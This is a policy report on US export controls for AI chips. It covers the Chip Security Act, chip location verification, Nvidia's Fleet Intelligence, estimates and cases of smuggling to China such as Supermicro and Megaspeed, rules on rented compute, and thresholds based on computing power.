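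How long a chip stays silent is more informative than whether it is silent on a given day. Suppose an exporter's customers have 100,000 chips, of which 2,000 are offline for ordinary reasons on a given day, and another 200 are silent because smugglers have taken them. Only 9 per cent of the 2,200 silent chips are stolen, so an inspector who checked them all would mostly find chips awaiting repair. If 95 per cent of the ordinary faults are fixed within a month, 100 of the faulty chips are still silent alongside the 200 stolen ones, and two-thirds of the chips still silent are stolen. Silence is therefore most useful as a reason to ask the owner for an explanation, with a deadline after which an inspector visits.

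Chips in storage or in transit cannot respond to location checks because they have no power or network connection. A distributor may have thousands in a warehouse, and months can pass between a chip's sale and its first use. If someone diverts a chip during that time, the server never receives a first reply from the approved site, but it also receives none from a chip that is still waiting for installation. At this stage a regulator has to rely on hand-over records, seals and warehouse visits. It could also require the buyer to connect each chip by a set date after delivery, which would at least limit how long a missing chip could be mistaken for one that has not been installed yet.

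### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 (Smith, 2025, *New Senate Bill Proposes Security Measures*). Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, introduced the House version (U.S. Congress, 2025, *Chip Security Act*) on 15 May, with seven co-sponsors including the Illinois Democrat Bill Foster. The original Senate bill would have given companies 180 days to equip chips for export with location verification and required licence holders to report any chip found in the wrong place, according to PolicyRisk's summary, *Chip Security Act*.

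Huizenga drafted an amendment that August to attach the act to the annual defence bill, but the act remained a separate measure. On 26 March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a rewritten version by 42 votes to none, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*. Asianet Newsable reported that supporters cited a congressional finding that the Chinese developer DeepSeek had used restricted Nvidia chips, and criminal charges that month over an alleged smuggling scheme.

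The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that the extra work at BIS under the committee's version would occupy ten full-time employees and cost $12 million up to 2031. These employees would write the rules, process licences, look for unlicensed exporters and prepare reports to Congress. The estimate does not mention inspectors, so if the department chose site audits, companies would presumably have to carry out or pay for most of them.

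The defence bill offered the act its best route into law, since Congress has passed one every year for half a century. Huizenga submitted a new amendment to the House bill in June 2026. In July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from the Office of Senator Jim Banks, reported that the Senate's bill would include the act and two other measures on chips and chipmaking equipment. Pressure grew in November, when Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, became involved in a scandal connected with Megaspeed, a Singapore customer under investigation over export controls. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* reported that the next House speaker backed the three measures and that the Trump administration had discussed them with legislators but not endorsed them.

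On 3 December, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the negotiators needed. People familiar with the talks told Eastland that the three bills had changed very little. As of early December 2026, the act is not law. The negotiators have yet to release the final text, both chambers have to pass the defence bill, and the president has to sign it.

### What the bill requires

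The most detailed recent version is Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, dated 28 June 2026, though the final text may differ. The amendment gives the Secretary of Commerce one year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for every covered product that a company exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country. The mechanism must make it possible to reliably verify whether someone has illegally diverted the product to a "destination of concern", meaning a country under a US arms embargo or any other country the Secretary names.

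Showing that a chip is not in a particular country is easier than finding out exactly where it is. An exporter to Singapore would have to show that its chips had not gone to China, and a reply from the chips within 10 milliseconds would do that without identifying the building they are in.

The definition of a mechanism covers all the methods described above. The Secretary may accept periodic site audits, attestations, timed signals through a trusted server, or anything else that gives "significant confidence" that the product has not gone to a forbidden destination. The requirements may vary by region and company. An attestation must come from an American company, its subsidiary or another body the Secretary considers reliable. An American signer must also certify that it keeps continuous, secure control of the chips, including their repair and disposal.

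Before any of this takes effect, the Secretary must study the options and report to Congress within 210 days of the bill's signing, then propose regulations within 270 days of it. If the president signs the bill at the end of December 2026, the report would be due in late July 2027, the proposed rule in September and the final rule in December. The requirement must be consistent with the Secretary's recommendations in the report, so the department has considerable freedom to decide how strict it will be.

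The bill has become more flexible since its introduction, as a comparison of the June text with Rehman's account of the earlier versions shows.

| | May 2025 | March 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted methods | Location verification | Audits, timed signals and others | Audits, attestations, timed signals and others |
| First requirement due | 180 days | One year | One year |
| Duty to report problems | Yes, within 180 days | Final rule must include it | Final rule may include it |
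| First study of stronger methods | One year | Two years | Two years |
| Stronger methods judged appropriate | Secretary must require them | Secretary may require them | Secretary may require them |

The change to the reporting duty could matter more than the longer deadlines. The March version required companies to tell BIS whenever a mechanism failed to confirm that a chip was in order, after a reasonable time for repairs, which provides the follow-up needed when chips stop responding. The June version let the Secretary omit this requirement. A company might then see that hundreds of chips had stopped responding without having to tell anyone under this rule.

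The Standard, in a Reuters report from early December, writes that the act would require chipmakers to track their processors and notify the government if they suspect that chips have reached prohibited users. The June text permits the department to impose both requirements, but the department could also accept audits instead of tracking and omit the duty to notify.

The Secretary may also keep a registry of chips exported from the United States that lists each chip's location and current end user, and may demand the necessary information from anyone who designs, makes, sells, ships or guards the chips. Rehman argues that the registry should be compulsory because it would help with enforcement now and with checking a treaty later.

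The act does not direct the Secretary to require kill switches, features that stop a chip from working in certain places, or physical changes to hardware for location checks. It does not cover chips in the United States, chips for uses other than data centres, or foundries that make other companies' designs. The Secretary may waive the requirements if they place an undue burden on American competitiveness and conflict with national security, and if existing powers cannot deal with competition from foreign chips that escape the rules. The Secretary must give Congress 30 days' notice of a waiver and a quantitative justification for it.

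### The dispute over feasibility

In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill and called its tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster told *MIT Technology Review* in November that Nvidia's representatives had discussed the technical details with him and reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this" (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation.

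Foster has a reason to present the bill as practical because he sponsors it, and the association has a reason to present it as impractical because its members would have to comply. Their statements can still both be true. Nvidia's engineers may well be able to make a chip answer a server, and the association may be right that nobody has shown how well such a system performs across millions of chips whose owners want to defeat it.

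The objection applies less to site audits, which need no new technology because an inspector can read a chip's serial number directly. The June text also limits the initial requirement to techniques that are feasible when the act becomes law, and it does not require new hardware for location checks. If timed signals turned out to be unreliable, the Secretary could require audits. It remains uncertain whether a cheap, automatic check would catch a determined smuggler, and neither the association's letter nor Foster's recollection provides a test of that.

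Foster wants to go further. He told the magazine that he would introduce a bill in 2027 requiring advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, which would be verified before the chip could connect. Such a system would control the use of chips as well as check on them, so a wrong result could stop an honest customer's work.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia already had a tool that does part of what the bill would require. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, software that lets customers monitor their chips' performance across several data centres and can indicate which country the chips are in. The software was optional at first. By early November 2026 Nvidia reportedly required cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted official partner status (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*).

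On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds outside the United States to use the software. It said this would let customers verify the identity and location of their products when BIS audits them. Huang, who had returned as chief executive, said Nvidia was expanding its "compliance programs and safeguards". The company also promised to keep checking equipment at customers' sites after delivery. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* points out that Nvidia specified no penalties for customers who fail to comply. The company also did not say when the requirement would start or which chips it would cover.

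The software relies on cryptographic attestation, in which each chip signs a report about itself. Voltgrid News, again citing Tech Times, says Nvidia supports this only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, the two generations after the H100 and H200. If so, a neocloud with older chips could install the software but could not verify those chips this way. Like any location test, the check could also confirm that a chip was in Malaysia without detecting that a prohibited customer was using it from abroad.

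Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, but no outside party has checked this figure. Nvidia gave no total for comparison, so any estimate of the share is rough. Epoch AI estimates that the world had about 20 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If the covered chips are mostly Blackwells, each about two and a half times as fast as an H100, they come to about 250,000 H100-equivalents, or just over 1 per cent of that stock. The stock has grown since, so the current share is probably smaller.

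A comparison with neoclouds alone gives a somewhat higher figure. The neocloud company Firmus plans a campus in Batam, Indonesia, with up to 170,000 Nvidia GPUs and 360 megawatts of power, according to Zawya's *NVIDIA unlocks AI compute at scale*. That is about 2.1 kilowatts per GPU, including everything else on the site. Nvidia expects its neocloud partners to have eight gigawatts installed by the end of 2026, as reported in Asianet Newsable's *CRWV, NBIS, IREN Stocks Jump Overnight On Nvidia's Blowout Q2*. At the same power per chip, they would have

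8,000,000 kW / 2.1 kW ≈ 3.8 million GPUs,

and 100,000 would be less than 3 per cent of them. Older chips draw less power, which would make the total larger and the share smaller. The eight gigawatts also include American neoclouds, to which the new requirement does not apply. When it is finished, the Batam campus alone could hold more GPUs than the software covered in November.

Coverage should rise as foreign neoclouds install the software. But the announcement leaves out the large American cloud companies, businesses that buy servers for their own use, and resellers who handle servers before anyone switches them on.

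## Chips that tracking misses: smuggling, rented access and untracked production

Even a registry with working location checks would miss some of the computing power that Chinese companies use. Smugglers divert chips after a legal sale and keep them offline. Other chips stay at their registered address in Malaysia or Indonesia while a Chinese company rents them over the internet. Chinese factories also make AI chips that never appear in an American company's sales records.

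### Estimates of smuggling

Nobody has counted the smuggled chips, so researchers extrapolate from known cases. The estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled into China in 2024 comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a working paper by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. The paper draws on reports from six news outlets, including one about a single order of 2,400 H100s worth $120 million. It also cites 132 listings for export-controlled chips found on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although the paper calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

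They then ran a simulation that repeatedly picks a random value for each unknown and records the spread of the totals. The main route in the model runs through shell companies, which buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and pass them to vendors in China. CNAS assumes 38 to 150 vendors, each selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. The geometric means of these ranges are roughly 75 vendors and 1,550 chips, which gives

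75 × 1,550 ≈ 116,000 chips,

not far from the published median. The low ends of both ranges together give under 8,000 chips, and the high ends 1.8 million.

The model also allows for one to ten cloud companies that serve as fronts, each ordering 10,000 to 100,000 chips and diverting at least 40 per cent of them. The paper puts the chance that smugglers used this route on a large scale in 2024 at only one in five. It may have underestimated the route, since the biggest cases alleged since then involve single large buyers. The paper also warns that its estimates may be too high, because it models how smuggling could succeed but not how it could fail. Its final estimate is between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips.

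Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been diverted to China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's AI computing power and 3 per cent of the world's. The estimate covers 2024 and 2025 and combines two methods. One adds up alleged diversions outside China and scales the total up for undetected cases, and the other estimates sales on China's grey market. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips probably comes from that estimate, but ChinaTalk's median for actual chips was 378,000.

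| Estimate (90 per cent interval) | Chips in 2024 | Chips in 2025 | H100-equivalents, both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | – | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Two cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for almost 90 per cent of the computing power in the alleged diversions in Epoch AI's database. No court had decided either case when Epoch AI published its estimate in April 2026. The estimate also depends heavily on how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found about a quarter of all smuggling, but allows for anything from 10 to 80 per cent. If they had found 100,000 chips, the true total would be 1 million at the low rate and 125,000 at the high one. The grey-market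 method is only a partial check because it takes its number of vendors for 2024 from CNAS.

### The $2.5 billion server case

In March 2026, federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three men with conspiring to divert American servers to China. They were Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder of the company that made the servers; a manager in its Taiwan office, who was still a fugitive; and a broker. According to Fortune (2026), the company is Supermicro, the chips were Nvidia H200s and B200s, and prosecutors have not accused the company itself.

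The Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* alleges that a company in Southeast Asia, called Company-1 in the indictment, ordered the servers as if for its own use. After delivery, a shipping firm allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. The defendants and Company-1's executives are accused of forging documents to persuade the manufacturer's compliance staff that Company-1 was the end user.

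The widely reported $2.5 billion is what Company-1 spent on servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors quantify only part of the alleged diversion, at least $510 million worth of servers in a few weeks of April and May 2025. But they also allege, in a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, that most of the servers Company-1 bought went to China. The Justice Department stresses that the charges are only accusations.

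When the manufacturer audited Company-1 in August 2025, the defendants allegedly filled a warehouse with dummy servers, physical copies that did not work. They prepared some of these for a Commerce Department inspection. Surveillance cameras recorded the broker and an associate using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies.

Other cases are smaller or less well documented. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* alleges that three people tried to send millions of dollars' worth of chips to China through Thailand. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports charges against a Chinese national over 917 smuggled servers. By November 2026, the US government had charged 17 defendants in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration, according to a joint Commerce and Justice department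 statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*.

### The Megaspeed case

Shilov's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI processors* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore cloud company, began in 2023 as an offshore unit of 7Road, a Chinese gaming and cloud firm with state investors. Megaspeed committed to buying about $2 billion of Nvidia chips within a year. Many went to its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The Business Times' *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed's unit* cites trade records showing more than 200 shipments of restricted Nvidia technology to Speedmatrix between June 2024 and June 2025.

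By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware containing at least 136,000 GPUs, according to a press investigation that Epoch AI quotes. Nvidia's staff found servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at its sites. The difference of about 50,000 GPUs is the main public evidence of diversion. Smugglers may have taken the chips to China, but some may have been in storage or in transit, and the two totals may not cover the same dates. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

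According to Business Today, Shanghai Century Litong allegedly helped move about 240,000 Nvidia chips, worth $7.5 billion, into China. Some reports connect the $7.5 billion figure with Megaspeed instead. Both companies reportedly belong to the business network of Alice Huang, Megaspeed's former chief executive. The figure is well above Megaspeed's known purchases, so if the allegation is accurate, many of the chips must have come from elsewhere.

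The US has been investigating possible export violations since 2024. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that the Commerce Department asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025 and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean authorities in June. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed that month, and the Justice Department later took over the criminal investigation. By 3 December 2026, the US had put Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, on its trade blacklist, and the data-centre company DayOne had cut ties with the unit, according to Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026).

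Singapore is investigating whether someone made false declarations about where servers were going. The police found insufficient evidence that Alice Huang had committed such an offence, but warned her for playing down her role at Megaspeed. HeadTopics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches* reports that inquiries into the company and six other people continue. It also carries a headline about Indonesian police finding empty server racks at a Megaspeed subsidiary.

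Malaysia's trade ministry announced an investigation of Speedmatrix, a Megaspeed subsidiary, on 13 November 2026, three days after the trade minister said the government had not opened one. According to The Korea Times' *Malaysia probes Megaspeed subsidiary over possible AI chip diversion* (2026), Speedmatrix needed no permit to bring chips into Malaysia, but anyone re-exporting high-performance American AI chips has needed one since July 2025. Customs officials are trying to find out whether any of the chips left the country and, if so, whether legally.

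Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In December 2025 it said that inspections and reviews by the US Commerce Department, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had found no evidence of illicit transfers. The Malaysian ministry now says that Speedmatrix "has never been cleared". Nvidia has said that it found no evidence of diversion, and Observer reports that Jensen Huang said Nvidia had counted every GPU deployed at Megaspeed. That count would miss any GPUs that Megaspeed had bought but never installed.

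### When each tool would have worked

An audit of the buyer, Company-1, could have raised suspicions in the Supermicro case before the largest orders shipped. Epoch AI estimates that Company-1 bought roughly 80,000 chips. An eight-chip H100 server draws 10.2 kilowatts, so at that rate the chips would need about 100 megawatts before cooling, as much as a very large data centre. The indictment alleges that Company-1 could not store all the servers it bought. A supplier that asked for its electricity contract and building plans would have had good reason to stop the sale, unless the executives had forged those documents too.

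Audits after delivery did less well, because auditors who looked only at boxes and labels could not tell a dummy from a real server. They could have switched on a random sample of servers and tested each chip with a cryptographic challenge, which a dummy would fail. Inspecting large orders does not guarantee that chips won't be diverted either. Epoch AI's list of allegedly diverted chips includes an order so large that Nvidia had to send staff to check the installation.

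A location check would have revealed a problem later than a good audit of the buyer. If the rules had required every chip to connect within 60 days of delivery, the servers allegedly diverted by mid-May 2025 would have been overdue by mid-July, a few weeks before the manufacturer's audit. They would already have been in China, but the manufacturer could have refused further orders.

A registry would have listed the servers at Company-1's address, because everyone who filed a report had a reason to give that address. Inspectors would mainly have used it to find out which serial numbers to ask for. CNAS drafted a simple version that BIS could adopt under its existing powers. Anyone who moved or sold more than 100 controlled chips abroad within three months would have to report the chips' serial numbers, new owner and new address by the end of the following month. A smuggler would presumably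 not report the last move, but honest sellers would give BIS an up-to-date list of large buyers.

In *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, proposes controlling chip transport through certified distributors, preapproved shippers and digital waybills. Company-1 allegedly had the servers repacked after receiving them, so these controls would have to cover later shipments as well as the one leaving the factory.

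In the Megaspeed case, American officials visited Speedmatrix's data centres in September 2024 and saw some chips still in their boxes, according to UDN's *禁售的輝達AI晶片是否流向中國*, a Taiwanese summary of a *New York Times* investigation. They suspected diversion but had no firm proof, since a boxed chip may be waiting for installation. If there had been a deadline for connecting each chip, Speedmatrix would have had to explain any that missed it. A registry would also have identified each of the 50,000 missing GPUs once Nvidia had finished its count.

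Better tools would not have removed the political delay. Nvidia kept Megaspeed as a customer for about nine months after the visit, and blacklisting Speedmatrix took over two years. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict sales to Megaspeed. ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China.

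Some diversion happens entirely within China, so checking which country a chip is in would not detect it. Business Today reports that Northwestern Polytechnical University, which is on the US export blacklist, bought two H200s from a Chinese supplier in October 2026. The US had allowed sales of that chip to approved Chinese customers, so these two could have entered the country legally.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

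A whistleblower could have exposed the alleged Supermicro scheme earlier than any of these checks, because Company-1's executives, the brokers and perhaps the people who repacked the servers knew about it while it was going on. Singapore's 2025 investigation of suspected server fraud began with an anonymous tip, according to Profit by Pakistan Today's *Singapore probes Nvidia chip shipments to Malaysia as U.S. tightens export controls* (2025). CNAS says the investigation led to three arrests over $390 million of equipment.

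The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay whistleblowers who report chip smuggling. Senators Mike Rounds, a Republican, and Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the bill, and the Senate passed it in May 2026 and sent it to the House. Under the terms reported in Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*, a person whose original information leads to a successful case could receive 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected. BIS would have 120 days from enactment to open a secure reporting platform. It would have to begin investigating a credible report within 60 days and update the whistleblower every 30 days. The bill would bar employers from punishing staff for lawful reports and federal employees from claiming rewards for information they came across in their work.

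The model for these rewards is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, which has paid more than $2.2 billion in awards since 2011. CNAS notes that the tips came from at least 130 countries and infers that they led to between $7 billion and $22 billion in penalties. It recommends that foreigners qualify for chip rewards too, since most violations probably happen abroad. It also recommends letting private citizens sue violators on the government's behalf and keep part of the penalty.

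BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023 for selling to Huawei, and a whistleblower's share of such a fine would be $30 million to $90 million. But the reward comes out of money that BIS collects, so an employee is more likely to be paid for reporting a large American manufacturer than for reporting a shell company with an empty bank account. BIS also needs investigators to follow up the tips, and CNAS put the bureau's enforcement budget at only about $55 million in 2025.

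### Rented chips

A Chinese developer can rent chips in Johor by opening an account, then upload its data and code, train a model and download the result. The chips stay in the rack, so they pass every location check and match their registry entries. Epoch AI's smuggling estimates exclude this use.

Renting access to advanced chips also appeared to be legal for years. BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power because the provider ships nothing to the customer, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly apply those words to renting. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then rose into the top ten importers of AI chips, partly to serve Chinese customers, according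 to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). BIS now maintains that the 2023 wording always covered rented computing power.

Megaspeed provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia. If investigators found all 136,000 of its GPUs there, they could answer the smuggling question but would still need to find out who had been using the chips. According to reporting cited by Senator Maria Cantwell, Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on advanced Nvidia chips in overseas data centres. The *New York Times* reported, according to Hindustan Times, that a Malaysian data centre known as A201, due to open in 2027, will use hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia servers to supply computing power to a Chinese technology company.

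To find out who uses its chips, a cloud company has to check its customers much as a bank does. It establishes each customer's legal identity, who owns it and where its ultimate parent has its headquarters. It then has to ask whether the customer is renting for itself or for someone else, because a newly registered firm in Singapore could pass the capacity on to a developer in China. It can also check whether the order fits the customer, since a firm with six employees and no products has little obvious use for 5,000 GPUs. The cloud company can do all this without reading the customer's data, but it needs ownership records, which are poor in some countries, and has to be willing to turn down a large contract.

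### The November 2026 rule

The November rule makes suppliers and data centres responsible for these checks. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that a data centre will exceed the limit of 12 million TPP (about 750 H100s) for customers based in China or another restricted country. The limit applies to one site or linked sites that share work. The National Law Review notes that it also covers access through an intermediary. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that it covers customers that train models for a restricted company or supply that company with models.

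A supplier cannot avoid the rule by not asking about a data centre's customers. If the data centre will not provide that information, the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use. The rule also applies after chips are installed. A data centre that bought its chips for permitted customers needs BIS's authorisation before it starts renting more than the limit to restricted customers. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

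The separate licence requirement for Malaysia, Singapore and the three other newly listed countries applies regardless of who the data centre's customers are. American-owned recipients in those countries are exempt if they report to BIS every month. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains that the government can add countries to the list. It may also respond with import restrictions if other governments tolerate evasion.

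A Chinese company could get around the rule by renting 700 H100s from each of several unconnected data centres, staying below the limit at every one, although it could not easily combine them in a single training run. The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose which videos or products to show people, according to The Vanguard USA. Chips that rank videos can also train language models, so a data centre would need some way to confirm what its customer was running.

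The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that BIS had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers to regulate rented computing. The House has passed that bill, but it is not law. Another measure, the AI Overwatch Act, contains provisions against remote access by Chinese AI companies, and Eastland lists it among the three measures that congressional leaders agreed to attach to the defence bill. If Congress passes the AI Overwatch Act, the government's legal position should be stronger.

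### Chips made in China

Huawei is the best-known Chinese designer of AI chips. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), a Chinese foundry, makes its Ascend chips, except those containing parts that Huawei obtained from TSMC through shell companies. A registry that began at TSMC's factory would have recorded those parts under the wrong customer and missed SMIC's output.

Epoch AI's figures allow a rough upper limit on that output. It puts the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of alleged diversion at about a quarter of what China had acquired through legal imports and its own production by the end of 2025. Those two sources together therefore come to about 1.2 million. Legally imported H20s account for some 220,000, which leaves

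1,200,000 − 220,000 = 980,000

The upper limit for chips from Chinese factories is just under 1 million H100-equivalents. The true figure must be lower, because that limit also counts other Nvidia chips that China bought legally, such as the H800. If the average Chinese chip had half the computing power of an H100, the limit would correspond to just under 2 million chips.

Chinese developers have generally preferred Nvidia's chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by early 2025 whose hardware is known, only two used Chinese chips in training, according to CNAS. It attributes the demand for smuggled chips to their better performance, larger supply and more mature software. Developers may have switched to Chinese chips since then, but in Epoch AI's cases smuggled chips could still sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, which suggests that buyers did not see Chinese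 chips as full substitutes.

On these figures, it is therefore still true that few companies can make advanced AI chips. Chinese production is at most about 5 per cent of the world stock of 20 million H100-equivalents, and it comes from a small number of factories. But an American registry has no access to those factories. For a government trying to measure China's computing power, the gap is much larger, because domestic chips could make up as much as half of the Chinese total.

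Without China's cooperation, outsiders could estimate its chipmaking capacity from the machines its foundries buy. China will account for about 20 per cent of ASML's revenue in 2026. The Match Act, the third measure attached to the defence bill, would make foreign toolmakers seek American permission to service restricted machines in China, and those requests would give some indication of which plants were running. If China joined an international registry, inspectors could count chips as they left SMIC's plants, as Shavit proposed for factories elsewhere.

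## Thresholds counted in chips and computing power

Even with a perfect count of the world's AI chips, a regulator would have too few inspectors to examine every one of the thousands of holders, so it needs a rule for choosing among them. Most rules governments have tried are based on computing power, either the amount a developer used to train a model or the amount a company or country holds.

### The parts of a trigger

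Every trigger has four parts: what the regulator measures, the level that triggers the rule, whom or what the measurement covers, and what happens then. The November 2026 rule on rented chips measures the total processing performance (TPP) that a data centre provides to restricted customers, and the supplier needs a licence once that reaches 12 million. The other parts matter as much as the level. If the same level applied to everything a data centre owned, the rule would catch any company with a hundred ordinary eight-chip H100 servers.

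| Rule | Measure | Level | Whom it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order, 2023 (revoked 2025) | Computation in a training run; peak speed of a cluster | 10²⁶ FLOP; 10²⁰ FLOP/s | Developers; cluster owners | Reports to the government |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Total training computation | 10²⁵ FLOP | Providers of general-purpose models | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
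| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 (rescinded 2026) | TPP imported | 790 million | Most countries | Limit on further exports |
| US draft, early 2026 (withdrawn) | Chips | 1,000; 100,000; 200,000 | Foreign buyers | Monitoring; government assurances; investment in the US |
| BIS rule, November 2026 | TPP provided to restricted customers | 12 million | Data centres outside the US | Licence for the supplier |

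A company that passes a threshold has not necessarily done anything wrong, and its model may be harmless. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* therefore treats training computation as a filter for selecting models that need closer examination. More computation tends to produce a more capable model, and a more capable model can do more harm, but neither relationship is exact. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that definitions built on several layers of proxies can stop serving their purpose, especially once companies start managing the number instead of the risk. A threshold counted in chips adds another proxy, because it measures only how much training a company could do.

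Testing what a model can do would be more direct than measuring the computation used to train it, but a developer can only test reliably after spending the money on training. Competent testers can also reach different conclusions, and they can't easily prove that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Computation is easier to estimate in advance and check afterwards, so it is suitable for choosing which models to test. The test results then determine what to do about those models.

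A threshold should miss few cases that deserve scrutiny and catch few that don't. These aims conflict, because a lower threshold catches more of both. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* counts two models above 10²³ FLOP in 2017 and more than 200 by the time it was written, so a threshold that is highly selective at first can soon require a regulator to review hundreds of models.

Computation should also be easy to measure. Developers already estimate a run's computation when they plan it, and cloud companies bill by the chip-hour, which an auditor can convert into FLOP. But the industry has no standard way of counting, so two developers could do the same work and report quite different totals. Most published estimates include only the final round of pre-training, in which a model learns from a large general dataset. The EU's total also includes later fine-tuning and the computation used to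 generate artificial training data.

A good threshold is also hard to evade by splitting up chips or computing work. A company could divide its chips among subsidiaries, or rent from three cloud companies that each see a third of the work. Rules can require adding up everything under common ownership, but someone then has to find out who owns what. Finally, the threshold has to stay current, which is the hardest requirement for a fixed number to meet.

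### Converting chips into training runs

The time that a training run takes is

*t* = *C* / (*N* × *s* × *u*),

where *C* is the computation in FLOP, *N* the number of chips, *s* the peak speed of each and *u* the share of that speed the run achieves. Take H100s at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and 40 per cent utilisation. For 100,000 chips to reach 10²⁶ FLOP takes

10²⁶ / (100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 million seconds,

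or about 29 days. A thousand chips would need about 290 days to reach 10²⁵ FLOP.

| H100s | Time to 10²³ FLOP | Time to 10²⁵ FLOP | Time to 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 6 months | 50 years | 500 years |
| 1,000 | 3 days | 290 days | 8 years |
| 10,000 | 7 hours | 29 days | 290 days |
| 100,000 | 42 minutes | 3 days | 29 days |

A regulator can use the same formula to convert a training threshold into a chip threshold if it assumes a maximum length for a training run. If no run lasts more than six months, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP needs at least 1,600 H100s, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs at least 16,000. The regulator could then monitor only holders above those numbers. A developer willing to train for longer could stay below the limit, but its model might be out of date before it was finished.

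A training threshold applies to a training run that a developer has completed or plans to carry out, and the regulator usually learns of the run from the developer. A chip threshold applies to computing capacity, which outsiders can check through sales records and inspections. It also covers companies that never train a large model, such as a business that uses all of its 100,000 chips to answer customers' questions.

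In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligent AI, published a draft treaty with a much lower limit. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a monitored facility, and training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal. Sixteen H100s would take about five years to reach 10²⁴, so an unmonitored cluster could hardly break the ban by itself. The draft would miss very few cases but would subject many others to needless scrutiny, because sixteen chips fill only two servers, and many university departments and small companies have that many. The trade-off makes sense only to someone who shares MIRI's view that even one missed project could be catastrophic.

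### The American and European training thresholds

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds* estimates that this was roughly five times the computation used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and reports no known model above the threshold. The order was thus meant for the next generation of models and placed no burden on companies for those already on sale.

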